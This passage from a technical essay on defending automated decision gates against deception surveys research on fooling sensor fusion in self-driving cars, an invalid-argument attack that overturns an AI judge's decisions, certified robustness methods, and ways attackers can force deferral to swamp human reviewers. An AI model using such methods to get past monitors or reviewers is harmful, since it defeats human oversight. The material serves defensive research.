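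One of these attacks adds a plausible but invalid argument for the wrong answer, without giving the model any instructions. It overturned 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions. A second model or a human reviewer would read the same argument and might be misled too. When a customer claims a refund, it would be better to ignore the customer's text and look up the payment in the company's own records.

### Cameras, radar and lidar under attack

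The best measurements of what separate sensors add come from self-driving cars. Many combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this protects against attack only on the assumption that nobody attacks all the sensors at once. Few researchers have tested that assumption. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that only a few targeted the combination of sensors.

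In the strongest test, which took place on a real road, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tried to hide a parked car from an approaching car that had a camera, radar and lidar (*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*). Small drones held up two pieces of cardboard with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre. Metal foil on the cardboard deflected the radar waves, a printed pattern misled the camera software, and the position of the boards added false lidar points.

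Before the attack, the lidar, camera and radar software detected the parked car in 97%, 99% and 100% of frames. With the cardboard in place, they detected it in 4%, 7% and 0%. The system counted the car as detected if any one sensor found it, but it still missed the car in 90% of frames. A designer who multiplied the ordinary miss rates of 3%, 1% and 0% would have expected the system to almost never miss the car.

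Zhu and colleagues then fed these results into Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo stopped the car eight metres short of the parked car when there was no attack, but crashed in both scenes when there was one. In the last few metres the sensors picked up the parked car in about a quarter of frames, but Apollo ignores isolated detections so that it doesn't brake for every false alarm.

This attacker knew everything about the perception software and could choose the road. The attack also needed careful calculation. On 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar, calculated positions hid the car 94% of the time, compared with 1% for random positions. An older attack, which put a 3D-printed object on the car's roof, almost completely defeated the camera and halved the lidar's detections. It didn't affect the radar, so it never hid the car from the full system. Jones's lemma therefore held well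 until an attacker found a way to fool all three sensors.

A system can also have two sensors but rely mostly on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked five camera-radar systems, one sensor at a time. Some camera attacks imitated the blur an attacker can cause by aiming sound at the camera's stabiliser. The mildest vertical blur cut one system's detection score by a fifth, from 0.363 to 0.290, and made another's distance errors three and a half times as large.

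Attacks on the radar had little effect. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered the two object detectors' scores only from 0.380 to 0.370 and from 0.575 to 0.559. Zhou and colleagues fairly describe this as robustness, but it also means that the radar is a poor check on the camera. The detectors generally find objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match them, so if the camera misses a car, the radar is unlikely to correct the error. These attacks degraded the sensor data but were not designed to produce a particular wrong answer, so they are better evidence about lost accuracy than about false confidence.

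Making a car detect an object that isn't there is closer to M-deception. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching fake images and lidar points into 400 recorded scenes, and the detector reported the phantom car or pedestrian in 85.5% of them. They edited the data directly, which assumes that a real attacker could produce both signals with lasers and keep them aligned. The detector, PointPillars, works on lidar points, so the fake points alone may account for much of the result.

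Khan and Hasan counted any detection with a confidence above 0.5. The median confidence was 0.79 for phantom cars and 0.56 for phantom pedestrians, so a gate set at 0.90 would have stopped at least half of each. But a car that waited for 90% confidence before braking would hit real pedestrians.

An attacker may not need to fake the second signal. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that faked only lidar points and beat all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. The attack places the fake points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The camera image shows something in that direction, but its distance is hard to judge from the image, so the camera doesn't contradict the lidar.

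Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and robots. They conclude that combining sensors makes a system more robust against attacks on one sensor, but attackers who plan for the combination can still bias the result. They also think many published attacks would be hard to carry out. A fake usually has to last for many frames while both vehicles move, and faking an object within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult.

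### Tests that provoke a response

An adversary who knows what the system will look for can prepare a fake in advance. An active test makes this harder by requiring a response the adversary can't predict.

Militaries identify friendly aircraft with a test called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar station sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. In modern systems the right answer depends on both the challenge and a secret key, so replaying a recording of an old answer fails. If the answer contains 16 unpredictable bits, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right.

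An enemy could instead relay the challenge to a real friendly aircraft and pass on its answer. But a detour of 15 km each way would delay the answer by 100 microseconds, so it would seem to come from an aircraft 15 km beyond the one on the radar screen.

A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder can fail. The board of inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown concluded that this had probably happened.

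Zhang and colleagues describe similar defences for cars. To fake a radar echo without inside knowledge, an attacker has to watch the radar's signals and predict the next one, so some radars vary their frequency pattern at random. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable fingerprint, but researchers have already successfully attacked some of these lidars. Random pulses also wouldn't have stopped Zhu and colleagues' cardboard, because foil deflects any signal that reaches it.

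Another active test is to move and look again. A wooden gun that looks real from 5,000 metres may look fake from the side. But the adversary must not have prepared for the new view. When Zhu and colleagues drove their car up behind the parked one from the left, from the right and from directly behind, their car detected it in only 12%, 9% and 9% of frames. They had designed the cardboard to work over a range of approaches, so a small change of angle barely helped.

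Maurin describes an active test that worked in war. On the night of 5 January 2025, a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk didn't know whether Ukrainians still held a trench at Kotlyne, which its men were due to occupy the next day. The Ukrainians knew that the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin used it to call for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently their prisoner. The soldiers began to search the trench.

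The soldiers had no time to prepare a false response and probably didn't know that anyone was testing them. Their response also came through the drone's camera, which the Russians didn't control. If nobody had appeared, the Ukrainians would have learned much less. Suppose they had thought there was a 50% chance that Russians held the trench, and a 60% chance that Russians in the trench would react to such a call. Seeing no reaction would then have lowered their estimate of the chance of a Russian presence only to 29%.

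An adversary who can watch a check may learn more from it than the checker does. When the Russians sent men to look, they were also checking a doubtful report against a second source, which was sensible but gave away their position.

### What a signature proves

An operator can also check where data came from. A camera with a secret key can sign each picture it takes. It computes a short digest, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel of the file, and signs the digest with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

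Having the camera sign each picture would block attacks that edit pixel values afterward. It would not stop an adversary from placing a foam drone in front of the lens, because the camera would sign that picture too. A signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest. Garbo did send the message that helped keep German divisions at Calais, but he was a double agent working for the British.

Someone who steals the signing key can sign anything. An old picture also keeps its valid signature, so the signed data should include the time and place, and the system has to check them. A missing signature is weak evidence of tampering, because many cameras don't sign their pictures and ordinary resizing or compression breaks a simple signature. Each program that processes the file can sign its own version, but that gives attackers more keys to steal.

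Signatures are most useful on evidence from someone other than the person who benefits from it. If a customer signs a note attached to an insurance claim, the signature only confirms that the customer wrote it, which was not in doubt. A hospital's signature on the bill is much better evidence, because the customer can't produce it alone.

### All channels or a majority

A designer with several good channels still has to decide how many must agree before the system acts. Now suppose that each channel in the three-channel system that identifies friendly aircraft recognises a friendly aircraft only 95% of the time, independently of the others. The system sends any aircraft it doesn't clear to a human, and it counts a jammed channel as a failure to confirm.

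| Channels that must confirm | Hostile aircraft cleared, independent channels | Hostile aircraft cleared, shared trick | Friendly aircraft sent to a human | Friendly aircraft sent to a human, one channel jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no others fitted | 50% | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Any two of three | 50% | 44% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| All three | 12.5% | 32% | 14.3% | 100% |

A majority rule across three independent channels gives no more protection than a single channel if the enemy fools each one half the time. If the enemy fools each channel 10% of the time, a majority rule clears 2.8% of hostile aircraft, and a rule that requires all three channels to agree clears 0.1%.

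Requiring all three channels to agree leads to about twenty times as many reviews of friendly aircraft as a majority rule does. If one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, reviewers would see about 190 disagreements between channels for each one that involved a hostile aircraft, and might well start to blame the sensors every time.

Under the stricter rule, the enemy can also send every friendly aircraft to a human by jamming any one channel, and that may be all they want. An operator with a growing queue will be tempted to let the system ignore the jammed channel and rely on the other two. If the channels are independent, this doubles the share of hostile aircraft the system clears, from 12.5% to 25%, and jamming a second channel raises it to 50%. A majority rule that counts silence as a failure to confirm works much better. With one channel jammed, it still clears about 90% of friendly aircraft,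 and the enemy has to fool both of the others.

Checks also take time. The two-minute test at Kotlyne was quick enough for a trench, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute.

The best rule for combining sensors depends on which mistake the adversary wants to cause. If a car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by faking one signal but has to blind every sensor to hide a pedestrian. Requiring more sensors to agree makes the car harder to stop but pedestrians easier to hide. When all the sensors must agree, the attacker has to fake every signal to stop the car but can hide a pedestrian by blinding one sensor. A sensor that the attacker can neither blind nor fake would help against both attacks, provided the system gives it enough weight to overrule the others.

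## Mathematical guarantees for abstaining under attack

When an operator has no independent sources to check, or the adversary can reach all of them, a designer can try to prove limits on what the adversary can do through the model itself. A test shows only that particular attacks failed, and better attacks have beaten many defences that passed their tests. A proof covers every attack within its stated limits, including those nobody has thought of yet.

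The most useful proofs for a gate are about systems that may decline to answer. These proofs differ widely in which attacks they cover and in how many honest cases the system must decline.

### Voting over noisy copies

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same however an attacker alters the input, as long as the total change is below some size. Randomised smoothing can produce one for any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible version. It has four steps:

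1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if it doesn't clearly lead.
4. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that a noisy copy gets that answer.

If p is above one half, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the answer:

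R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

The proof works because altering the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the original one. In the worst case, the top answer's share of the votes falls to

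Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − size of change / σ )

With these numbers, a change of 0.5 leaves the top answer with at least 91% of the votes, and lowering its share to 50% takes a change of at least 1.16.

In the earlier linear example with 3,000 inputs, the attacker shifted each input by 0.02, which moved the image a distance of about 1.10. A radius of 1.16 would cover that attack, but smoothing could not give that classifier such a radius because the original image lay only 0.18 from the point where the label changes. With noise of 0.5, about 64% of the noisy copies would get the right label, and the formula would give a radius of 0.18. To get larger radii, engineers have to train the classifier on noisy images, which makes it less accurate.

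Cohen and colleagues measured that loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their smoothed classifier was right with a certified radius of at least 1.0 on 37% of the photographs. With no attack and no certificate required, it was right on 57%. An ordinary network of the same design was right on about 76% in Gursoy and Mansard's tests. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

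Smoothing is also slow. To support p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the classifier must give the same label to at least 688 noisy copies, with no exceptions. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per photograph, and each photograph took 110 seconds.

### A gate that requires a certificate

An operator can use a certificate as a gate by acting only on certified answers. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski tested this rule on ImageNet with a radius of only 0.14 in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the photographs, so a human would have to review the other 29.9% even with no attacker.

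Only 56.1% of the photographs were both certified and right, so one certified answer in five was wrong. The certificate covers whether an attack can change the answer, not whether the answer is right, so a classifier that mistakes a bomber for an airliner can still have that answer certified. An operator would still need a confidence threshold for ordinary errors.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also offer a gate that needs less computation because it replaces most of the sampling with a confidence threshold, which they tune on unlabelled honest inputs. It runs the network 51 times per photograph instead of 2,000, and it certified 56.1% of the photographs. Its guarantee is weaker. On average over honest starting inputs, an attacker can change the answer and still get it approved at most 5% of the time.

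Like selective risk, this average can hide an attack. The guarantee allows 500 altered answers in 10,000 inputs, so an attacker who alters 200 inputs may succeed every time by choosing ones on which the low-compute check fails.

Other methods avoid sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The linear example has a constant of 5.48 and a raw score of −1, so no change smaller than 1/5.48, or 0.18, can reverse its answer. Smoothing gives the same radius, but sampling adds a chance of error. The largest LipNeXt networks, with one to two billion parameters, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

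Certified accuracy is much higher on small images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised the share of handwritten digits that were both classified correctly and certified at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. On small photographs in ten categories, *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) improved on an earlier smoothing method by up to 6.4% at a radius of 0.5.

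Some of the cases that a certified gate declines are probably safe. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certificates with real attacks on a system that detects network intrusions. The system withstood the attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. The comparison is loose, because the attack tests left out inputs that the system already got wrong and measured the size of changes differently. But it suggests that an operator who acts only on certified answers sends human reviewers many cases where an attacker could not easily have changed the answer.

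### Capping confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Smoothing can certify a confident label for noise, because even a meaningless image can have a stable label. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) proved an upper bound on the classifier's confidence, which is more useful for such inputs.

Their method carries a range of possible values through the network. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The unit's output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The next layer starts from those limits, and so on to the end of the network.

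At the last layer, the limits show how far any category's raw score can lead any other's. With ten categories, if no lead can exceed 1, the confidence can be at most

1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−1)) = 23%

so no attack within the allowed range could pass a reasonable gate. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle receives a photograph of a chimpanzee. Whatever an attacker does to the pixels, within a limit of 0.01 each (about two and a half brightness steps), the confidence stays below 22.7%.

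In an ordinary network, the ranges widen at each layer until they are useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained their network with a penalty for high ceilings on unrelated photographs from a collection of 50 million. They then calculated a guaranteed AUROC, which assumes that every unfamiliar image reaches its ceiling.

On house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97% against each of four kinds of unfamiliar image, for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The network classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary network.

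The guarantees were much weaker for the small photographs. With the penalty on the easiest 80% of the unrelated images, the guaranteed AUROC against similar photographs from other categories was 42.3%, below the 50% of random guessing. Penalising all the images raised it to 54.2%, but the AUROC without an attack was then 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network. An operator would have to send many more familiar images for review to catch the same share of unfamiliar ones. The method works best when unfamiliar inputs look very different from familiar ones, but an adversary will try to make them look similar.

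The classifier lost little accuracy because the guarantee doesn't restrict how it treats familiar inputs. It labeled about 90% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 71% for an earlier network that used the same technique to certify its labels. But the guarantee doesn't cover slightly altered pictures of familiar objects.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. (Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but it is unrelated to a gate's coverage.) A gate can act when the set contains one answer and call a human when it contains several or none.

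To build the sets, an operator collects honest cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave to each right answer. For a 90% guarantee with 99 cases, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest of those probabilities. If the cutoff is 0.20, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 others, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set excludes the right answer only if that answer ranks in the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

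An attack deliberately moves the right answer down the ranking, which destroys the symmetry. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee under small changes to the input. They also proposed the first remedy, which uses smoothing.

The remedy requires a proven limit on how much an attack can change each probability. If the limit is 0.10, the operator lowers the cutoff from 0.20 to 0.10. Any answer that belonged in the set before the attack then stays in it, so the 90% guarantee still holds. The table applies both cutoffs to three invented radar tracks.

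| Track | Hostile | Friendly | Neutral | Ordinary set (cutoff 0.20) | Robust set (cutoff 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, before the attack | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | Hostile, friendly | Hostile, friendly |
| Same track, after the attack | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | Friendly | Hostile, friendly |
| Honest friendly track | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | Friendly | Hostile, friendly |

The ordinary gate acts on the attacked track and gets it wrong, while the robust gate sends it to a human. To keep its guarantee, the robust gate must also send the honest friendly track to a human. If an attacker can shift a model's output further, the gate needs a lower cutoff, larger sets and more reviewers.

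Researchers have worked on tightening the limit and reducing the computation it requires. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) derives the limit from the network's Lipschitz constant. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input, but its guarantee holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break this guarantee, so the system has to draw fresh noise each time.

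Even when the guarantee holds, it is too weak for a gate, because it limits the error rate across all cases rather than among those on which the gate acts. Suppose the gate acts only when a set contains one answer, which happens in 5,000 of 10,000 cases. A 90% guarantee allows 1,000 of the 10,000 sets to miss the right answer, and all 1,000 could be among those 5,000. The gate would then be wrong in 20% of the cases on which it acts.

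### When the adversary can submit anything

All these guarantees assume a limit on how far the attacker can move an input, but many attackers have no reason to stay close to an honest input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It bounds both the learner's errors and its needless rejections whatever the adversary submits, but the learner has to see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to answer.

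The method needs the whole batch of inputs because an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal on its own, but together the copies form a suspicious cluster.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for a rival classifier that gives the same answers on all the training data but different answers on many test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees with the first classifier on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

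In a simple example, a track is hostile if its speed lies between two unknown values. In the training data, every hostile track has a speed between 200 and 300 km/h, and every harmless one is below 120 or above 500. Rules that fit these data can disagree about a track at 400 km/h. If the test batch contains many tracks between 300 and 500 km/h, Rejectron rejects them. If it contains few, classifying them can't cause many errors.

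Errors on accepted inputs are provably rare. The true rule fits the training data, so it is a possible rival. If the classifier were wrong on too many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron also rarely rejects inputs needlessly, because it never rejects a training example. Honest test inputs come from the same population as the training examples, so few of them can fall in the rejected region.

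With n training examples and n test inputs, both rates are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

ε = √[ (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ] + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of possible rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. For a range of speeds, d is 2, because no range can include two speeds and leave out one between them.

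For d = 2 and δ = 1%, the bound is 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. An operator can lower the limit on one kind of failure by raising the limit on the other, but the increase is large. With 10,000 examples, cutting the limit on errors to 1% raises the limit on needless rejections to 57%.

These limits apply to the whole batch. If an attacker controls 2% of a million inputs, a 0.9% limit still allows about 46% of the hostile inputs to succeed. With 10,000 inputs and a 7.6% limit, the guarantee gives no protection against that attacker.

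A linear classifier with 3,000 inputs has a VC dimension of about 3,000 and would need roughly 1.9 billion training examples and as many test inputs to reach 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no other algorithm can do much better for every family of rules. The guarantee therefore matters in principle but gives no useful number for a large neural network.

It also assumes that one fixed rule from a known family gives the right answer in both training and use. If the best rule in the family is wrong 2% of the time, no method can guarantee that errors and needless rejections will both stay below 5%.

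A simple experiment suggests that the idea can help even without a useful bound. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each one. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without looking at the test batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% under this attack. A second model, trained only to tell test inputs from training inputs, could reject most of the copies while rejecting few ordinary letters. This attack was crude, and more varied copies would have been harder to catch.

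### Making the guarantee practical

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule, which can take impractically long even for simple families of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that an easier subroutine is enough and that no method can work with a weaker one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete efficient algorithms for families such as linear classifiers.

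Those algorithms assume that the training data follow a convenient pattern, such as a normal distribution. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) make the same type of assumption but cover more kinds of rule much faster. One such kind of rule is a list of alternative conditions, such as "hostile if fast and low, or silent and inbound". Their method repeatedly looks for a feature that is far more common in the test inputs than in the training data, and rejects the inputs that have it.

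Designers can't simply drop the assumption. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, with arbitrary training data, deciding whether to reject a whole batch is as hard as judging each input. They also proved that an efficient solution for linear classifiers would solve a problem that most experts think is intractable. They avoided this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before the test begins. An air force could do something similar by flying its own aircraft past its radar.

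### One input at a time

A radar operator usually can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a version of the problem in which inputs arrive one by one, and an adversary can insert as many of their own as they like. The learner answers or abstains, then finds out the right answer. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the adversary didn't insert the input.

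Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found nearly the best possible results. Suppose first that the learner knows what honest inputs look like. It keeps a list of all the rules that fit what it has seen, and a score for how much they could still disagree about honest inputs. If either answer would leave the score high, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave the higher score, so each mistake cuts the score by at least a quarter. The score starts below (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes in T rounds:

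mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected needless abstentions ≤ 2T/β

The designer chooses β. In 10,000 rounds with d = 2, setting β to 10,000 limits the learner to 64 mistakes and an average of two needless abstentions, even if the adversary supplies thousands of the inputs and reacts to every answer. Setting β to 100 lowers the limit on mistakes to 32 but raises the limit on needless abstentions to an average of 200.

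The results are much worse if the learner doesn't know what honest inputs look like. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves this with an adversary who divides 10,000 rounds into about 100 blocks, each with inputs from a different source. Only one block is honest, and the learner can't tell which. In each round, abstaining therefore has about a 1% chance of being needless, and answering has a similar chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, it can expect on the order of 100 failures in total.

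*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first general method for this harder case, and Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions. Ignoring constants, a learner can hold mistakes to 100 with 100·d needless abstentions, or to 10 with 1,000·d. This result assumes that the adversary chooses all the hostile inputs in advance. The best limits are weaker when an attacker tunes inputs by reading confidence scores. For a linear classifier with ten inputs, they include a term of at least 100,000.

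An operator should therefore collect a record of honest inputs before an adversary has a reason to interfere. The learner also has to find out whether its answers were right, which NATO often could not do over Kosovo.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the same approach to machines that take a series of actions by imitating an expert and have to recognise when to hand back control.

### Forcing the system to defer

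All these methods prevent wrong actions by abstaining, so an adversary can still try to make the system abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter an image until its noisy copies split almost evenly between two answers, which usually makes smoothing abstain. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack on conformal prediction that makes the prediction sets as large as possible.

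In the sequential theory, abstaining on a hostile input carries no penalty. That is reasonable if the system can ignore the input, but a gate sends it to a person. An attacker could therefore overwhelm the reviewers without violating any of these bounds.

A designer can prove that an attacker cannot force deferral on some images. Under smoothing, a change to the input reduces the certified radius by at most the size of the change. If the gate requires a radius of 0.14 and the attacker can make changes of up to 0.14, a clean image with a radius of 0.28 will still pass after the attack, apart from sampling error. Only images with a smaller radius can be forced into deferral. Protecting more of them requires a more robust classifier rather than a different threshold.

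Rejectron's guarantee also limits the damage by holding needless rejections of honest inputs to ε. Beyond that, the attacker has to submit one hostile input for each extra case in the queue. An operator can make this harder by charging for submissions or limiting the number from each source.

### Whether a real decoy falls within the limits

Certified radii are smaller than they sound. The table compares the radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example with the total size of several changes to a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, which contains 150,528 numbers.

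| Change to the image | Total size | Within a radius of 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| One number from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 100 numbers by 25 brightness steps | 0.98 | Yes |
| Every number by one brightness step | 1.5 | No |
| Every number by four brightness steps, as in the TriScore test | 6.1 | No |
| A sticker on 5% of the image, changing each number by 0.4 | 35 | No |

The sticker is 30 times too large for the certificate to cover, and a sheet of foil-covered cardboard in front of a car would presumably be even further outside its limit. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of people who post explicit images online and have to get them past automatic filters. They made conspicuous changes, such as putting a large coloured rectangle over the picture, and didn't need subtle ones.

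A decoy that did fall within the radius would be worse for the defender. If a foam drone's radar echo is close enough to an armed drone's, a certificate for the armed drone guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label. The certificate assumes that a small change in the signal never changes the right answer, and a decoy maker tries to violate that assumption.

The other guarantees have similar gaps. One limits confidence near unfamiliar inputs, but a good decoy looks familiar. Robust conformal prediction assumes that every attacked input is an altered version of one drawn from the population of non-deceptive cases, but a foam drone built as a decoy doesn't come from that population.

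Only the guarantees for arbitrary inputs could cover a decoy, and only if the sensors record some difference between it and the real thing. Suppose foam drones fly slower than armed ones. The rules "armed if the echo is strong" and "armed if the echo is strong and the speed is high" would both fit data from before the decoys appeared, but they would classify the decoys differently. Once enough decoys arrived, Rejectron would detect this difference and send the decoys to a human.

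If the sensors record no difference between an armed drone and a foam decoy, no fixed rule can classify both correctly.

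## Choosing what to review by stakes and by chance

When a classifier can't tell a decoy from the real thing, an operator can still choose which cases a person reviews by using criteria that don't depend on the classifier's score, such as what the action would do (fire a missile, for example) or a random draw. An enemy who forges a confidence of 0.99 then has no effect on which cases are chosen.

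### Review by consequence

To review by consequence, an operator changes the gate to

act alone if the action is reversible and s(x) ≥ t; otherwise send x to a human.

If stakes determine what gets reviewed, irreversible and lethal actions always go to a person. A low confidence score can add scrutiny, such as a second reviewer, but a high score never removes the human review.

Chow's rule helps explain why the threshold should disappear when the stakes are high. If an error is M times as bad as a review, the machine should act alone only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − 1/M. For M = 10,000, that is 99.99%. An operator would need about 30,000 trials in a row without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the system is that reliable. Those trials would also have to include the enemy's future tricks, which nobody can arrange.

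The system has to judge consequences from information the attacker doesn't control. A bank can read the size of a transfer from the transfer itself, and firing a missile is dangerous whatever label the target has. But if the system attacks vehicles without review when its classifier labels them empty, the attacker only has to forge that label. Attackers can also avoid review by splitting an action into smaller ones. If a bank reviews transfers above $10,000, a thief can send several of $9,900, so the bank has to add up transfers to the same recipient.

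Doing nothing can also be irreversible, and that is harder to guard against. If a classifier labels an enemy bomber "friendly", the air-defence system doesn't fire, so a rule that requires review only before firing never applies. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal analysis of countermeasures against military AI, describes a similar case in which an army sews a pattern onto its uniforms that makes its infantry invisible to the enemy's system. An operator could require review of every decision to ignore something, but air-defence systems ignore most of what they detect, so people would be back to checking nearly everything. Review by consequence therefore works best when dangerous actions are rare and somebody has to request them, but it gives little protection against an enemy who wants the system to stay idle.

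### Limits on place, time, targets and number

A commander can also restrict a weapon before launching it. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre for the law of war, uses the example of an imaginary drone that hunts armoured vehicles. The drone recognises 99% of them, but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it passed 20 buses in a day and its mistakes were independent, it would have an 88% chance of attacking at least one.

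The article suggests launching the drone at night and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. It would then encounter few buses, and those would probably be empty.

These restrictions still help if an enemy deceives the classifier. Suppose the enemy finds a way to make the drone mistake every bus for an armoured vehicle. The drone would attack the first bus it met, by day or by night, but a bus out at night and away from schools would probably have no children on board. With the restrictions in place, the likely harm hardly changes even though the classifier has become ten times worse at recognising buses.

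Some limits are much more robust than others. A clock enforces the time limit and a counter enforces the limit on strikes, so deceiving the classifier affects neither. An area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy may be able to mislead with false satellite signals. A limit on target type is the weakest, because the classifier usually has to enforce it. For example, a rule to attack only tanks doesn't protect a bus that the enemy has made to look like a tank.

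An enemy who places a decoy also chooses where the weapon strikes. The Lieber Institute article describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours, and notes that destroying a tank in an open field is much less dangerous to civilians than destroying one in a city. A commander who faces no deception might reasonably consider how likely each kind of strike is, but one who faces a deceiver should judge the area by the spot where a strike would endanger civilians most, because the decoy may be there. The worst case is then the number of permitted strikes multiplied by the harm that one strike could do at that spot.

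Kwik notes that some adversaries might want civilians to die, because the deaths would discredit the other side. In one of his examples, an adversary at a market hands out bags printed with a pattern that makes a nearby gun turret fire on the people carrying them. Limiting the turret to two shots would save lives, but limiting it to a set area would not help if the market lies inside that area.

An enemy can also exploit limits to survive. Four decoys can use up a weapon that is allowed only four strikes, and a column of tanks can wait for a time limit to expire. A commander who sets tight limits accepts more missed targets in return for fewer strikes on the wrong ones.

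### Reviewing cases at random

For cases that are too numerous to review in full, an operator can check a random sample. Suppose a person reviews a share q of the cases that pass the gate, before the system acts, and recognises a hostile one with probability d. The reviewer then stops any given attack with probability qd. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains G, and if the reviewer stops it, the attacker loses L. The attacker's average gain is

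(1 − qd)G − qdL

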